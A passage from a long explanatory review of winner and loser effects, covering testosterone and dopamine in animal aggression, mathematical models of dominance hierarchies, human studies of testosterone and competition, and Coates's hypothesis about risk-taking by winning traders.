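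Neither result settles whether experts still want to fight. In most of these experiments, the researcher brings the opponent to the mouse. Dai and Lin (2025), in *Dopamine modulation of aggression*, distinguish this reactive aggression from proactive aggression, in which an animal seeks out a fight. Aggressive mice will learn to press a lever to reach an intruder they can attack, and they come to prefer a chamber where they have fought before. Proactive aggression is closer to what a dominance drive means, but Dai and Lin note that most research on dopamine's role in aggression has concerned the reactive kind. An expert might still need dopamine to seek out a fight even if it no longer needs it to attack a mouse placed in its cage.

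Similar effects in insects involve different chemistry. *Neural circuits regulating social dominance implement a strategy* (2026) reports that activating dopamine neurons that signal reward promotes winning in male fruit flies, while another set, associated with learning from unpleasant events, contributes to defeat. In crickets, Rillich and Stevenson abolished the winner effect by blocking receptors for octopamine, a chemical messenger related to noradrenaline. The winner effect in crickets lasted no more than 20 minutes, so it doesn't require the lasting changes in the brain found in mice.

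### What testosterone contributes

The best evidence that testosterone matters comes from the mice that refused to fight. Stagkourakis and colleagues gave six of these mice a steady supply of testosterone through a small pump under the skin, and all six began to attack. None of the six mice given a pump without the hormone began to attack. Testosterone also made potentiation detectable in the attack circuit of these mice after they met an intruder.

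The dose was high. The treated mice averaged 39 nanograms of testosterone per millilitre of blood, compared with 17 in aggressive mice after five days of fights. The experiment shows that a lot of testosterone can turn a peaceful mouse into an aggressive one, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the smaller rise that follows a win.

It is also unclear whether the hormone strengthened the connection directly or made the mice fight, with the fighting then strengthening the connection. Stagkourakis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these possibilities. Their tests on brain slices favour a direct effect, because the treated mice that supplied the tissue had no training or other social experience. But those tests compared only four cells with five, from three mice in each group.

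Natural testosterone levels followed the behaviour at first. Aggressive mice had slightly more testosterone than non-responders even before their first fight. Their levels rose over the first three days of training but did not differ significantly between the third day and the fifth. Non-responders showed no rise. The hormonal half of the loop in Mazur's biosocial model had therefore levelled off in these mice after three days of wins.

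When Lin's group used light to strengthen the connection between the amygdala and the hypothalamus in mice, the mice became more aggressive but their testosterone did not increase. This result seems to conflict less with the challenge hypothesis than The Transmitter suggests. The Transmitter describes the hypothesis as treating testosterone as the main driver of aggression, but the hypothesis concerns how testosterone responds to social challenges, and stimulating the brain with light is not a social challenge.

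The two findings are compatible if testosterone acts before potentiation, making the connection easier to strengthen, and the strengthened connection makes the mouse attack. Adding testosterone would then produce both potentiation and aggression, as it did in the non-responders. Strengthening the connection directly would produce aggression without raising testosterone. On this account, testosterone affects how readily an animal learns from winning, but the memory of the wins is stored in the connections.

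The classic evidence for a hormonal winner effect comes from California mice. Stagkourakis and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Oyegbile and Marler, which found that winning raised testosterone in these mice and improved their ability to win later. Winning could have both effects without the testosterone causing the later wins. But testosterone might contribute, because Marler and Trainor found that brief pulses of it are rewarding, and a pulse after a fight could make the animal more willing to return to the place where it won.

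Rank shows a similar association. Nelson and colleagues found that top-ranked males had higher sperm counts and heavier salivary glands than bottom-ranked ones. Both traits depend on testosterone, which the researchers did not measure directly, partly because the evidence linking it with aggression is contradictory. Testosterone may have helped the top-ranked males reach their position, or being at the top may have raised their testosterone.

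### Evidence from females

Nearly all of this research used male rodents, mostly laboratory mice. *Aggression Results in the Phosphorylation of ERK1/2 in the Nucleus Accumbens*, a study of female Syrian hamsters, describes the neural mechanisms of female aggression as almost unknown, partly because female mice and rats rarely fight in standard tests. Female hamsters do fight, and those with fighting experience attack sooner than those without it and seek out opportunities for aggression. Fighting also produces long-lasting changes in their nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward.

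In female mice, the effect of repeated encounters on aggression depends on reproductive state. Abellán-Álvaro, Martínez-García and colleagues exposed mothers, and virgin females that lived with them and helped care for the pups, to male intruders from the fourth to the sixth day after the mothers gave birth (*Inhibition of the medial amygdala disrupts escalated aggression in lactating female mice*, 2022). The mothers became more aggressive with repeated tests, but the virgins never attacked. Inhibiting the medial amygdala blocked the mothers' usual increase in aggression on the second day of testing.

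## Can winner and loser effects create a hierarchy by themselves?

Every fight produces a winner and a loser, so winner and loser effects could together turn small differences within a group into fixed ranks. In mathematical models, even identical animals form a hierarchy this way if they fight often and the effects of each fight fade slowly. The evidence from real groups is weaker. In one species of fish, a loser effect that was strong in isolated pairs almost disappeared in groups of four.

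### Why differences in ability are not enough

A hierarchy is linear if the top animal dominates all the others, the second dominates all but the first, and so on. Small groups of many species have linear or nearly linear hierarchies. The obvious explanation is that the animals' ranks reflect differences in their ability.

Landau (1951), in *On dominance relations and the structure of animal societies*, showed that this explanation works only under demanding conditions. He measured how close a group of n animals is to a linear hierarchy with the index

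h = 12/(n³ − n) × Σ(v − (n − 1)/2)²

where v is the number of others that an animal dominates and the sum runs over all the animals. The index is 0 if every animal dominates equally many others and 1 if the hierarchy is linear. Landau cites a flock of ten hens in which the top three each dominated eight others, while the rest dominated 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top three must have formed a cycle, in which each dominated one of the other two, but h was still about 0.98.

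If a coin toss decided which member of each pair dominated, the average h would be 3/(n + 1), or 0.27 for ten hens. By a formula in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016), a perfectly linear hierarchy would then arise in about one in ten million flocks of ten, but in 37.5% of groups of four. A single linear group of four is therefore weak evidence that anything other than chance produced the hierarchy.

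Differences in ability raise h, but probably not enough to bring it close to 1. Landau used data from 200 staged fights between hens, in which comb size was the trait most closely correlated with winning (0.593). If dominance were correlated with ability only that closely, his formula would give an average h of about 0.52 for a flock of ten. Comb size is only one part of a hen's ability, so h could be higher, but it would come close to 1 only if very small differences in ability decided almost every fight. According to *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, this is because most animals are near the average, so many pairs are closely matched, and closely matched animals easily form cycles.

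In a second paper under the same title, Landau (1951) added the effects of earlier dominance. If an animal's chance of dominating another rises in proportion to the number it already dominates, the group moves only slightly towards a hierarchy, and in a large group the change is negligible. But if no animal ever challenges one that dominates at least two more animals than it does, a linear hierarchy is the only stable outcome. Earlier dominance can therefore produce hierarchies that ability can't, if its influence is strong enough. However, the rule about challenges requires animals to respond to one another's rank, which a winner effect does not.

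### How identical animals become unequal

In 1995, Bonabeau and colleagues proposed a model in which ranks emerge from fights alone. As *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) describes it, animals with equal strength start at random places on a grid and move around. An animal that tries to enter an occupied square fights the occupant for it. If F is an animal's strength, animal i beats animal j with probability

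P = 1/(1 + exp(−η(Fi − Fj)))

where η sets how much a difference in strength matters. The winner's strength rises, the loser's falls, and strength decays between fights. "Strength" here covers any lasting effect of past fights on the chance of winning, including confidence.

The group stays equal when there are few animals on the grid, but a hierarchy forms above a critical density. Malarz explains in *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph* that frequent fights maintain the hierarchy, but when fights are rare, the animals forget it faster than new fights rebuild it.

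Two identical animals are enough to show how this works. The two-animal version below is a simplification for illustration, not taken from Bonabeau and colleagues. Suppose that the animals fight ρ times per unit of time, that a win adds 1 to an animal's strength and a loss subtracts 1, and that strength decays at a rate μ in proportion to its size. Let D be the gap in strength between them. A win by the stronger animal widens the gap by 2, and a loss narrows it by 2. If the stronger animal wins with probability P, an average fight changes the gap by 2P − 2(1 − P), which equals 2·tanh(ηD/2). The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large. The gap therefore changes at the rate

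2ρ·tanh(ηD/2) − μD

For a small gap, this is approximately (ρη − μ)D. If ρη is greater than μ, equality is unstable, and one lucky win can start a lasting difference. If ρη is smaller than μ, the gap closes again. But fights can never widen the gap by more than 2ρ per unit of time, while the loss from decay keeps growing with D, so the gap can't settle above 2ρ/μ. With ρ = 1 and η = 0.5, the results are:

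| Decay rate μ | Gap at which the animals settle | Stronger animal's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 9.9 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | over 99.9% |
| 0 | no limit | approaches 100% |

When μ is 0.1, the loop gain is above one while the animals are nearly equal, so a small gap between them amplifies itself. Once the gap is large, the gain falls below one because an animal that already wins every fight can't win any more, and the gap settles at a stable size. Chance determines which animal ends up on top.

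Without decay, strength has no setpoint. An undefeated animal's strength rises by 1 with every fight, without limit, although its chance of winning cannot exceed 100%. This unlimited growth would change the animal's behaviour only if strength affected something besides winning, such as readiness to attack.

The ceiling also depends on how strength decays. Suppose decay narrowed the gap by 0.5 per unit of time, however large the gap was. Once the stronger animal won every fight, the fights would widen the gap by 2 per unit of time, so it would grow by 1.5 per unit of time indefinitely. A dominance drive can therefore still escalate without limit if it decays no faster when it is strong than when it is weak.

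Such details matter in the full model too. According to *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al*, Sousa and Stauffer traced the original sharp change between equality and hierarchy to assumptions that kept the model from reaching a steady state. When they changed the rule so that it could, the sharp change disappeared. Adding a feedback that made differences in strength matter more as the group became more unequal restored it. In *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, Lacasa and Luque reproduce the sharp change in the original model but argue that a later version has no true transition.

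Winner effects alone can produce a hierarchy, but they need more frequent fights or slower decay than winner and loser effects together. *A piecewise linear model of self-organized hierarchy formation* (2020) describes versions in which the winner gains strength and the loser's strength stays the same, and at least one of these versions also changes from equality to hierarchy. In the two-animal version without loser effects, equality becomes unstable only if ρη is more than twice μ.

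### Removing one of the two effects

Dugatkin's 1997 model makes it easier to separate winner effects from loser effects. *Data-Based Analysis of Winner-Loser Models of Hierarchy Formation in Animals* (Lindquist and Chase, 2009) describes the model's rules. A win multiplies an animal's strength, F, by 1 + W, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − L. Each animal fights only if its own strength is above a threshold. If both fight, animal i beats animal j with probability Fi/(Fi + Fj). If only one is willing to fight, it wins by default, and if neither is willing, nothing changes.

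Under these rules, loser effects alone tend to produce one clear leader and a poorly sorted group below it. Suppose that every animal starts with a strength of 10, stops fighting when its strength falls below 7, and loses 20% of its strength with each defeat. After one loss its strength is 8, and after two it is 6.4, so it stops. Two animals that have stopped fighting can't settle which of them ranks higher. Eventually only one animal is still willing to fight, and it dominates the others because they have given up, even though its own strength has never risen.

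With winner effects alone, strength never falls, so animals that start above the threshold keep fighting and can sort themselves at every rank, though this may take a long time. When Lindquist and Chase simulated four hens with only winner effects, each win adding 40% to the winner's strength, the eventual leader needed more than 300 interactions to establish her position.

In Dugatkin's model, ten straight wins that each raise an animal's strength (F) by 40% multiply it by about 29. Lindquist and Chase show that if wins and losses have effects of equal size on a logarithmic scale, Dugatkin's formula for the chance of winning becomes the same as Bonabeau's without decay. The same winning record then makes strength grow exponentially in Dugatkin's model and in equal steps in Bonabeau's, but the animal's chance of beating a given rival is identical in both. We therefore can't judge from F alone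 how domineering an animal has become, and rapid growth in F may not mean runaway escalation.

In a third model, which Hemelrijk published in 2000, unexpected results have larger effects. The winner gains one step multiplied by its rival's share of their combined strength. An animal nine times as strong as its rival would gain only 0.1 of a step by winning but lose 0.9 of a step by losing. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so the group's total strength stays constant except when an animal's strength reaches the minimum. An undefeated animal's strength would level off in such a group even without decay.

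### Animals that estimate their own ability

These three models don't specify whether winning changes an animal's ability or only its behaviour, but Perkes and Laskowski's model separates the two. Each animal has a fixed size, which it knows only roughly. It looks at its rival, estimates its own chance of winning and sets its effort accordingly. Size counts for 70% of an animal's performance and effort for 30%. After the fight, each animal revises its estimate of its own size using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

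As in the self-assessment hypothesis, a win raises the animal's estimate of itself. It then puts in more effort, which makes the next win more likely. A win over a larger rival raises the estimate more, because a small animal would have been unlikely to beat one.

Such learning slows as evidence accumulates. In a simpler example than Perkes and Laskowski's, an animal estimates its chance of beating a typical rival and at first considers every value equally likely. Its best estimate after w wins and l losses is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). The estimate starts at 50%, and the first win raises it to 67%, but the tenth win in a row raises it only from 90.9% to 91.7%. An animal with 50 wins and 50 losses also has an estimate of 50%, but its next win raises it only to 50.5%.

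In Perkes and Laskowski's simulations, the winner effect was likewise weaker in animals with many earlier fights than in novices. It remained strong in animals using a simpler rule that ignored how much evidence they already had. The weakening with experience depends on ability being fixed. An animal whose ability changes should give less weight to old results, so its recent wins would keep some of their influence.

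Unlike the earlier models, Perkes and Laskowski's simulations did not produce a stable linear hierarchy among identical animals, because the animals correctly learned that they were equals. Such a hierarchy did form when winning also made animals larger. Perkes and Laskowski therefore expect natural hierarchies to require real differences in ability, which may exist beforehand or develop because winners get, for example, more food. Accurate self-assessment then makes the hierarchy more stable and reduces fighting, since smaller animals learn to yield quickly.

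Mistaken estimates can last longer if animals avoid fights. In an earlier Bayesian model by Fawcett and Johnstone, unlucky animals often stopped fighting and so never discovered that they had underestimated themselves. In Perkes and Laskowski's model, they usually recovered, because every animal had to keep meeting others and sometimes won with little effort. Reinforcement learning models, in which animals learn from rewards instead of calculating probabilities, can give similar results.

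### Evidence from real groups

The most direct test is to let a group form a hierarchy, separate the animals until they have forgotten one another, and put them back together. If ability determines rank, the same hierarchy should form again. If the animals are equal and rank depends on who happens to win the early fights, the new order should be unrelated to the old one.

Chase, Tovey and colleagues (2002), in *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies*, did this with groups of four cichlid fish. Chase and Lindquist report the results alongside those for isolated pairs. The fish in both the groups and the pairs were separated for two weeks. A *pecking order press release* on Chase's website adds the number of groups in which every fish changed rank. The last two columns below show the results expected under each explanation if it were entirely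 correct and every hierarchy were linear.

| | Observed | Ability alone | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated pairs with the same dominant fish | 94% | 100% | 50% |
| Pairs within groups with the same dominant fish | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Groups with the same hierarchy | 27% | 100% | 4% |
| Groups in which all four ranks changed | 18% | 0% | 38% |

The results for groups fall between the two predictions. Ability clearly mattered, since the same hierarchy returned far more often than it would have by chance. But something about living in a group made the outcome much less predictable than it was in pairs. Winner and loser effects could have caused this by magnifying a few lucky wins.

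In at least one cichlid species, however, those effects look too weak to explain a stable hierarchy on their own. Chase and Lindquist describe another experiment in which previous losers lost 87% of their contests in isolated pairs but only 59% in groups of four, which was not significantly different from 50%. The species showed no winner effect in either setting. The 59% loss rate could still reflect a small loser effect.

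Lindquist and Chase compared models of winner and loser effects with the behaviour of real hens. They used 7,257 pecks and other attacks in 14 groups of four hens, recorded from the moment the birds met until they had formed stable linear hierarchies. In a simulation of Bonabeau's model for one of these groups, the ranks were fixed by the fifth interaction, while the real hens took much longer. The model also predicts that a hen with a much better record of wins and losses than her opponent will win almost every time. In the real groups, such a hen's chance of winning was about 10 percentage points lower than the fitted curve predicted. Dugatkin's model has the same problem, and Hemelrijk's predicts a straight line where the data form an S-shaped curve.

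This test may be too strict. Lindquist and Chase counted every peck as a separate win, although hens often peck the same victim many times in a row. If a burst of pecks has the effect of one win, their count exaggerates the winner's record. They also tested a version of Bonabeau's model in which strength doesn't decay between fights, and decay would limit a leader's advantage.

Chase and Lindquist propose a different explanation, based on groups of three. When three animals form a cycle, in which A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, one of them soon reverses its relationship with another. A linear order is much less likely to turn into a cycle. Their simulations of this rule match the hens well, including the brief periods when a hierarchy stops being linear. But they both derived and tested the rule on hens, and it doesn't explain why the animals break up cycles. The animals may watch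 one another's fights and recognise individuals, but the winner-loser models assume they don't.

Two studies of other mammals are more favourable to winner and loser effects. Bekoff (2000) reports that Dugatkin's model closely matched observations of coyotes, but only after modification. *Self organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population*, by Franz, McLean and colleagues, reports the first evidence from a wild population that these effects help to organise a hierarchy, in this case among male baboons in Amboseli, Kenya. Researchers cannot assign wins at random to wild baboons, so selection is harder to rule out than in a laboratory.

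## Does winning raise testosterone, aggression and performance in people?

Students who won a rigged video game did better in their next game than students who lost, but testosterone probably isn't the main reason. Mazur's biosocial model requires three links: winning raises testosterone, higher testosterone makes a person more aggressive or more eager to compete, and that person then wins more often. Winners' testosterone tends to rise more than losers' in real sporting contests, but there is hardly any difference when researchers decide who wins. Giving people testosterone has at most a small average effect on aggression, and in a large trial it did not make men more eager to compete.

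### From winning to testosterone

Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of competition outcome on testosterone concentrations in humans*, trace the biosocial model to research on male rhesus monkeys, whose testosterone rose after victories and fell after defeats. In 1980, Mazur and Lamb reported that men's testosterone rose after a decisive win at tennis compared with a defeat. But exercise alone can raise testosterone, so the winners and losers may have differed because they exerted themselves differently. In 1989, Gladue and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning men to win or lose a reaction-time task. The winners still had higher testosterone than the losers.

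Geniole and colleagues pooled 60 effect sizes from studies with more than 2,500 participants. An effect size of 1 would mean that testosterone rose one standard deviation more in winners than in losers.

| Contests | Number of effect sizes | Effect of winning rather than losing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.31 |
| Outside the laboratory | 27 | 0.43 | 0.21 to 0.64 |
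| In the laboratory | 33 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Result not rigged | 36 | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.52 |
| Result rigged by researchers | 23 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |

On average, winners' testosterone rose by about 8%, while losers' barely changed. Mazur's model predicts a fall in losers, so these results match only its prediction for winners.

Geniole and colleagues suggest that athletes care more about winning a match than volunteers care about winning a laboratory task. This is plausible, but researchers also rigged many of the laboratory contests and few of the contests outside the laboratory. When Geniole and colleagues entered both differences into one statistical model, neither had a significant effect of its own. Their data therefore don't show whether sport produces a larger response because people care about it or because the better competitor usually wins, and whatever makes someone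 better on the day might also raise their testosterone.

The timing of the first hormone sample adds to this worry. The effect was 0.59 when researchers took that sample more than ten minutes before the contest (0.38 after a correction for possible missing studies), but 0.09 when they took it later. If eventual winners' testosterone rises before the contest, an early sample makes that rise look like an effect of winning. But early samples might also give a more accurate baseline.

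Exercise could still explain part of the effect. The difference between the laboratory and the outside world remained when Geniole and colleagues controlled for whether a contest was physical, but that control doesn't account for how hard the winners and losers each played.

Most of the individual studies were also too small. If the pooled estimate for men in the laboratory is right, the average such study had a 13% chance of detecting the effect. The literature contains more significant results than studies this small should produce, which may reflect selective publication. Archer's 2006 meta-analysis, which had only 12 effect sizes, found the opposite pattern, a larger effect in the laboratory (0.38) than in sport (0.05). Winning itself may still have a small effect in men. Rigged contests gave an estimate of 0.11 for men, with a confidence interval that only just included zero.

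### From testosterone to aggression and competition

In a review of how people's testosterone responds to social situations, Geniole and Carré (2018) argue that a brief rise in testosterone might affect behaviour even if a person's usual level does not. A later meta-analysis by Geniole, Bird and colleagues, *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?*, offers some support. Aggression had a correlation of 0.054 with baseline testosterone and 0.108 with changes in testosterone. The correlation with changes was 0.162 in men and close to zero in women.

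Even in men, changes in testosterone accounted for less than 3% of the variation in aggression. The correlation also doesn't show which came first, because some studies measured aggression while testosterone was changing. Provocation could raise both.

Experiments that give people testosterone or a placebo avoid this problem. Across such experiments, Geniole and colleagues found that receiving testosterone correlated with aggression at 0.046, which was not statistically significant. This corresponds to a difference in aggression of about 0.09 standard deviations between the two groups. The upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to about 0.22 standard deviations, so a small effect remains possible.

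The average may also hide a larger effect in some people. Geniole, Procyshyn and colleagues (2019) gave men testosterone, used genetic data in their analysis, and reported that testosterone increased aggression. The meta-analysis cites their experiment as one where the effect depended on other factors, such as personality or provocation.

The best evidence on competitiveness comes from Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*. They randomly gave 1,000 men a testosterone gel or a placebo through the nose, and neither the men nor the staff knew which. Half an hour later, the men began tasks for real money. In one, each man chose between a fixed payment for every correct answer and pay that depended on beating others.

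Testosterone raised the share of men who chose to compete by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 7.9). It did not significantly change how competition affected their performance, or whether they rejected unfair offers in a bargaining game. The effect on willingness to compete was no stronger in men who described themselves as dominant. Testosterone also did not change financial risk-taking.

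This result is hard to reconcile with the biosocial model because the gel raises testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80%, at least six times the average rise of about 9% in men who win a contest. If a rise that large doesn't make men keener to compete, the smaller rise after a win probably doesn't either. Geniole and Carré were both on the research team, so the null result can't be attributed to a team of sceptics.

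However, the men in the trial had not just won anything, and testosterone may work differently in someone who has. Dreber and colleagues point out that they tested only men and a single dose, and that earlier studies with the same gel reported effects on aggression. So testosterone might affect how a man responds to provocation without making him seek out contests.

### The debate over cortisol

One defence of the model is the dual-hormone hypothesis, which holds that testosterone promotes dominance only in people with low levels of cortisol, a hormone released under stress. If it is right, an average over everyone would hide an effect in the low-cortisol group.

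Dreber and colleagues also tested this and found that the effect of the gel did not depend on the men's initial cortisol, for willingness to compete or for any of the five other outcomes they checked. They also looked for interactions between the men's natural levels of the two hormones. The only suggestive result went in the opposite direction from the hypothesis, and it disappeared when they excluded men with extremely high testosterone readings.

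*No Evidence for Associations between men's Salivary Testosterone and Responses* reports that, in men followed over time, self-reported competitiveness towards other men did not track changes in testosterone, cortisol or the combination of the two. Both studies measured natural hormone levels in saliva, which is less reliable than measuring them in blood, and neither result concerns aggressive behaviour. The hypothesis could still hold for aggression, but supporting it requires evidence from larger samples. Dreber and colleagues note that earlier hormone experiments often tested many interactions in few people, which makes false positives likely.

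Testosterone did not inflate men's confidence in a study of 1,000 men, according to PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, a testosterone boost doesn't make men overconfident*, so the study did not support the idea that the hormone helps people win by making them more confident. *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?*, a collaboration between research teams that had reached opposite conclusions, reports that testosterone also had no significant effect on the men's ability to resist intuitive but wrong answers. The number of men, their ages and the dose all match Dreber and colleagues' trial, so the two results may come from the same participants.

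### Close contests in tennis, judo and football

Most research on whether winners go on to win more has left out hormones. Smith and Dukas describe a 2017 study in which Page and Coates compared professional tennis players with similar rankings. Among men, the winner of a closely fought tie-break was more likely than the loser to win a later set.

The comparison depends on the tie-break being close. Suppose two players have the same ranking, but one is in better form that day and has a 60% chance of winning any set. Even if winning has no effect, the winner of the first set will win the second 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because the winner is more often the player in better form. If the first set instead ends in a tie-break so close that it amounts to a coin toss, the figure falls to 50%. Any excess over 50% would then be an effect of the first set's result.

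Real tie-breaks only approach this ideal. Smith and Dukas object that rankings do not capture recent training, tiredness, diet, sleep and mood, which can make the same person win twice. A closer tie-break weakens this objection but never removes it.

A lead can also change what the players stand to gain. Suppose that winning a best-of-three match is worth 100 to each of two equal players, and that a third set would take effort worth 10 from each. Reaching the third set is then worth 40, which is half of 100 minus the effort. In the second set, the leader gets 100 by winning and 40 by losing, so winning the set is worth 60. The trailing player gets 40 by winning and nothing by losing, so winning it is worth only 40. The leader has more reason to try hard, even if winning the first set has changed nothing in either player's mind or body. This wouldn't apply to an animal that meets a new rival.

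Cohen-Zada and colleagues (2017) also reported results in judo that suggest winner and loser effects in men but not in women, as in the tennis study. In football, Gauriot and Page (2018) tested whether scoring just before half-time gives a team psychological momentum, and Smith and Dukas report that this analysis did not suggest an effect. This doesn't directly contradict the tennis result, because a goal is not a completed victory and the half-time break may give both teams time to recover. But it does suggest that success doesn't always lead to more success, even among highly motivated competitors.

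### Randomly assigned winners

Smith and Dukas ran two experiments that avoid confusing the effect of winning with a player's form on the day. In the first, 219 students played two rounds of the shooting game Overwatch. They believed they were playing other students, but their opponents were computer programs. The researchers randomly assigned each student an easy or a difficult opponent in the first round. In the second round, everyone played an opponent of moderate difficulty, adjusted only for each student's gaming experience.

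Students gained a point each time they eliminated their opponent and lost a point each time their opponent eliminated them, up to a maximum score of 40. In the first round, assigned winners averaged about +21 and assigned losers about −20. In the second round, the winners did significantly better, by roughly four points.

In the second experiment, 166 students took a reading test with either easy or difficult passages. The researchers then told them they had scored in the top or bottom tenth, whatever their real result. When all the students took the same moderately difficult test, those told they had scored in the top tenth did better, but the evidence was much weaker (p = 0.04). The effect also varied with how much the students usually read.

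The effects may be larger than Smith and Dukas report. They give effect sizes (*d*) of 0.25 for the game and 0.16 for the reading test, but their test statistics imply differences of about 0.5 and 0.33 standard deviations. Their figures match Cohen's *f*, which is half of *d* for two groups of equal size.

Smith and Dukas expected smaller effects in women, but neither experiment found a significant difference between men and women. The game experiment included only 85 women, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that the winner effect is specific to men, which the tennis and judo studies seemed to support.

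Both experiments compared students who had won only with students who had lost, so we can't tell whether winning helped or losing hurt. If losing affects people more than winning does, as it does in some animals, most of the difference may come from the losers.

### Explanations that need no hormone

The self-assessment hypothesis could apply to people as well as animals. Someone who has just won may try harder or persist longer against the next opponent, while someone who has lost heavily may decide that effort is pointless.

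Smith and Dukas offer a related explanation, in which winners become assertive and losers become submissive because these are the best strategies for their apparent rank. People can also learn their rank from praise, deference or criticism, so on this account a person could start to behave like a winner without winning a contest.

In organised sport, winners may also get better draws. A player who wins tournaments rises in the rankings, and tournaments often place highly ranked players so that they don't meet one another in the early rounds. The player can then have a longer winning streak without having changed. Better draws can't explain the video game result, because the assigned winners and losers faced the same second opponent. Practice might explain it, because an easy first opponent may have given students a better chance to learn to aim.

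These explanations fit the experiments better than testosterone does. Smith and Dukas found a performance effect of about half a standard deviation in a rigged contest, but Geniole and colleagues found that such contests had almost no effect on testosterone. Women showed a similar performance effect, although winning did not raise women's testosterone relative to losing in the laboratory. Smith and Dukas did not measure hormones, so their game might have raised testosterone unusually strongly. But the simplest reading is that people can have a winner effect without a rise in testosterone, just as strengthening a connection in the brains of mice made them more aggressive without raising their testosterone.

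### Does the loop close in the same people?

None of these studies shows all three links forming a loop in the same people. *The role of social status and testosterone in human conspicuous consumption* describes an experiment that covered the first two. The researchers had 166 men win or lose at Tetris, measured the change in their testosterone, and then measured their interest in status goods and their behaviour in a bargaining game. But the men did not play a second contest, so the experiment couldn't test whether any change helped them win.

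A 2014 study by Zilioli and Watson comes closer to testing the whole loop. The researchers rigged a contest between men, measured their testosterone, and had the same men compete again on a later day. According to Geniole and colleagues' data, testosterone fell in the losers of the first contest and stayed almost level in the winners. But the study can't establish the whole loop, because the researchers assigned the result and not the hormonal response. A man whose testosterone held up might do well later for some other reason, such as greater confidence. To test the loop fully, researchers would need to assign wins at random, prevent the hormonal response in some winners, and see whether those men lost their advantage.

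The two meta-analyses allow a rough estimate of how much winning could raise men's aggression through testosterone. Winning rather than losing raises men's testosterone by 0.23 standard deviations. Levels before and after a contest are closely correlated, so changes vary less than levels do, and the same difference is about 0.33 standard deviations of change. If the correlation of 0.162 between changes in testosterone and aggression were entirely causal, a win would raise aggression through testosterone by only about 0.05 standard deviations (0.33 × 0.162). The effect on later wins would be even smaller in any contest that aggression alone doesn't decide.

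The video game provides a separate estimate of loop gain that includes every way one result can affect the next. The second opponent was an even match on average, so the assigned winners scored about two points above zero and the assigned losers about two points below. If scores followed a normal distribution, the winners would have beaten this opponent about 59% of the time and the losers about 41%. The loop gain, calculated as it was earlier for animals, is the difference between these rates, or about 0.18, compared with one third in animals. This is well below one, but it comes from a single win in a game that mattered little to the players. Repeated wins with higher stakes could have a larger effect.

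## Do traders on a winning streak take larger and larger risks?

They might, but research on traders' hormones hasn't shown it. John Coates, a former trader turned Cambridge researcher, proposed that a version of the winner effect pushes traders from profitable risks into reckless ones. He and Joe Herbert found that London traders made more money on days when their morning testosterone was high, but they did not test whether making money led to larger bets later. The largest experiment on whether testosterone makes men take more financial risk found that it did not.

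Although taking risks is not the same as seeking dominance, trading is a useful comparison because the proposed loop has the same form as the one for dominance and researchers can measure success in money.

### Coates's hypothesis

Collins (2015), in *The winner effect in humans*, quotes Coates's account of how he came across the winner effect at Rockefeller University and thought it matched the behaviour of traders in the technology bubble of the 1990s. Coates and Gurnell (2017), in *Combining field work and laboratory work in the study of financial risk-taking*, set out the hypothesis in roughly these steps:

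1. In a rising market, traders make above-average profits.
2. The profits raise their testosterone.
3. Higher testosterone increases their confidence and appetite for risk, so they take larger positions.
4. While the market keeps rising, larger positions bring larger profits, which raise testosterone again.
5. Testosterone eventually passes the level at which it helps. Traders then place ever larger bets on ever worse terms, until they lose more than they made during the streak.

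The last step relies on an inverted U, in which testosterone improves performance up to a point and harms it beyond that. Coates and Gurnell present this curve as speculation. Even if they are right, the curve describes performance, and a trader's appetite for risk could keep growing after his results had begun to suffer. The curve therefore doesn't set a level at which the loop would settle, and losses would have to stop it.

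Larger bets can also produce an inverted U even if the trader's judgement doesn't get worse. Suppose a trader wins 60% of his bets, and wins or loses the amount he stakes on each one. The middle column below shows the average compound growth of his capital over many bets.

| Share of capital staked | Long-run growth per bet | Capital after six straight wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.5% | 1.8 times the original |
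| 20% | +2.0% | 3.0 times |
| 40% | −0.2% | 7.5 times |
| 60% | −8.1% | 16.8 times |

A trader who stakes 60% of his capital on each trade will eventually lose nearly all of it, even if he is as skilled as one who stakes 20%. But during a winning streak he looks like the best trader on the floor, and his results give neither him nor his employer a reason to stop until the streak ends.

### Seventeen traders in London

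Coates and Herbert (2008), in *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor*, followed 17 male traders for eight consecutive business days. According to Yong (2008), in *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits*, the men were aged 18 to 38 and made trades worth £100,000 to £500 million. They gave saliva samples and recorded their profit or loss at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., before and after most of the day's trading.

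The University of Cambridge's *Research provides insight into irrational decision making during crashes and bubbles* reports that the traders' testosterone was higher on days when they made more than their daily average for the previous month. Morning testosterone also predicted profit over the rest of the day. In the passage Collins quotes, Coates writes that profits on high- and low-testosterone days differed by one standard deviation, which for some traders could amount to more than £500,000 a year in pay.

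One trader had a six-day winning streak in which he made twice his usual profit and his daily testosterone rose by 76%. This is the closest the study comes to showing the loop, but it is a single case, and luck alone could easily have produced the streak. If a trader has an even chance of a good day, the chance of at least six good days in a row out of eight is 1 in 32, and the chance that at least one of 17 such traders has such a streak is about 42%.

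Coates and Herbert ruled out some other explanations for the link between testosterone and profit. Daily questionnaires showed that none of the traders had received important personal news or eaten anything likely to affect their hormones much. Testosterone also rose on different days for different traders, so a market-wide movement can't explain the link.

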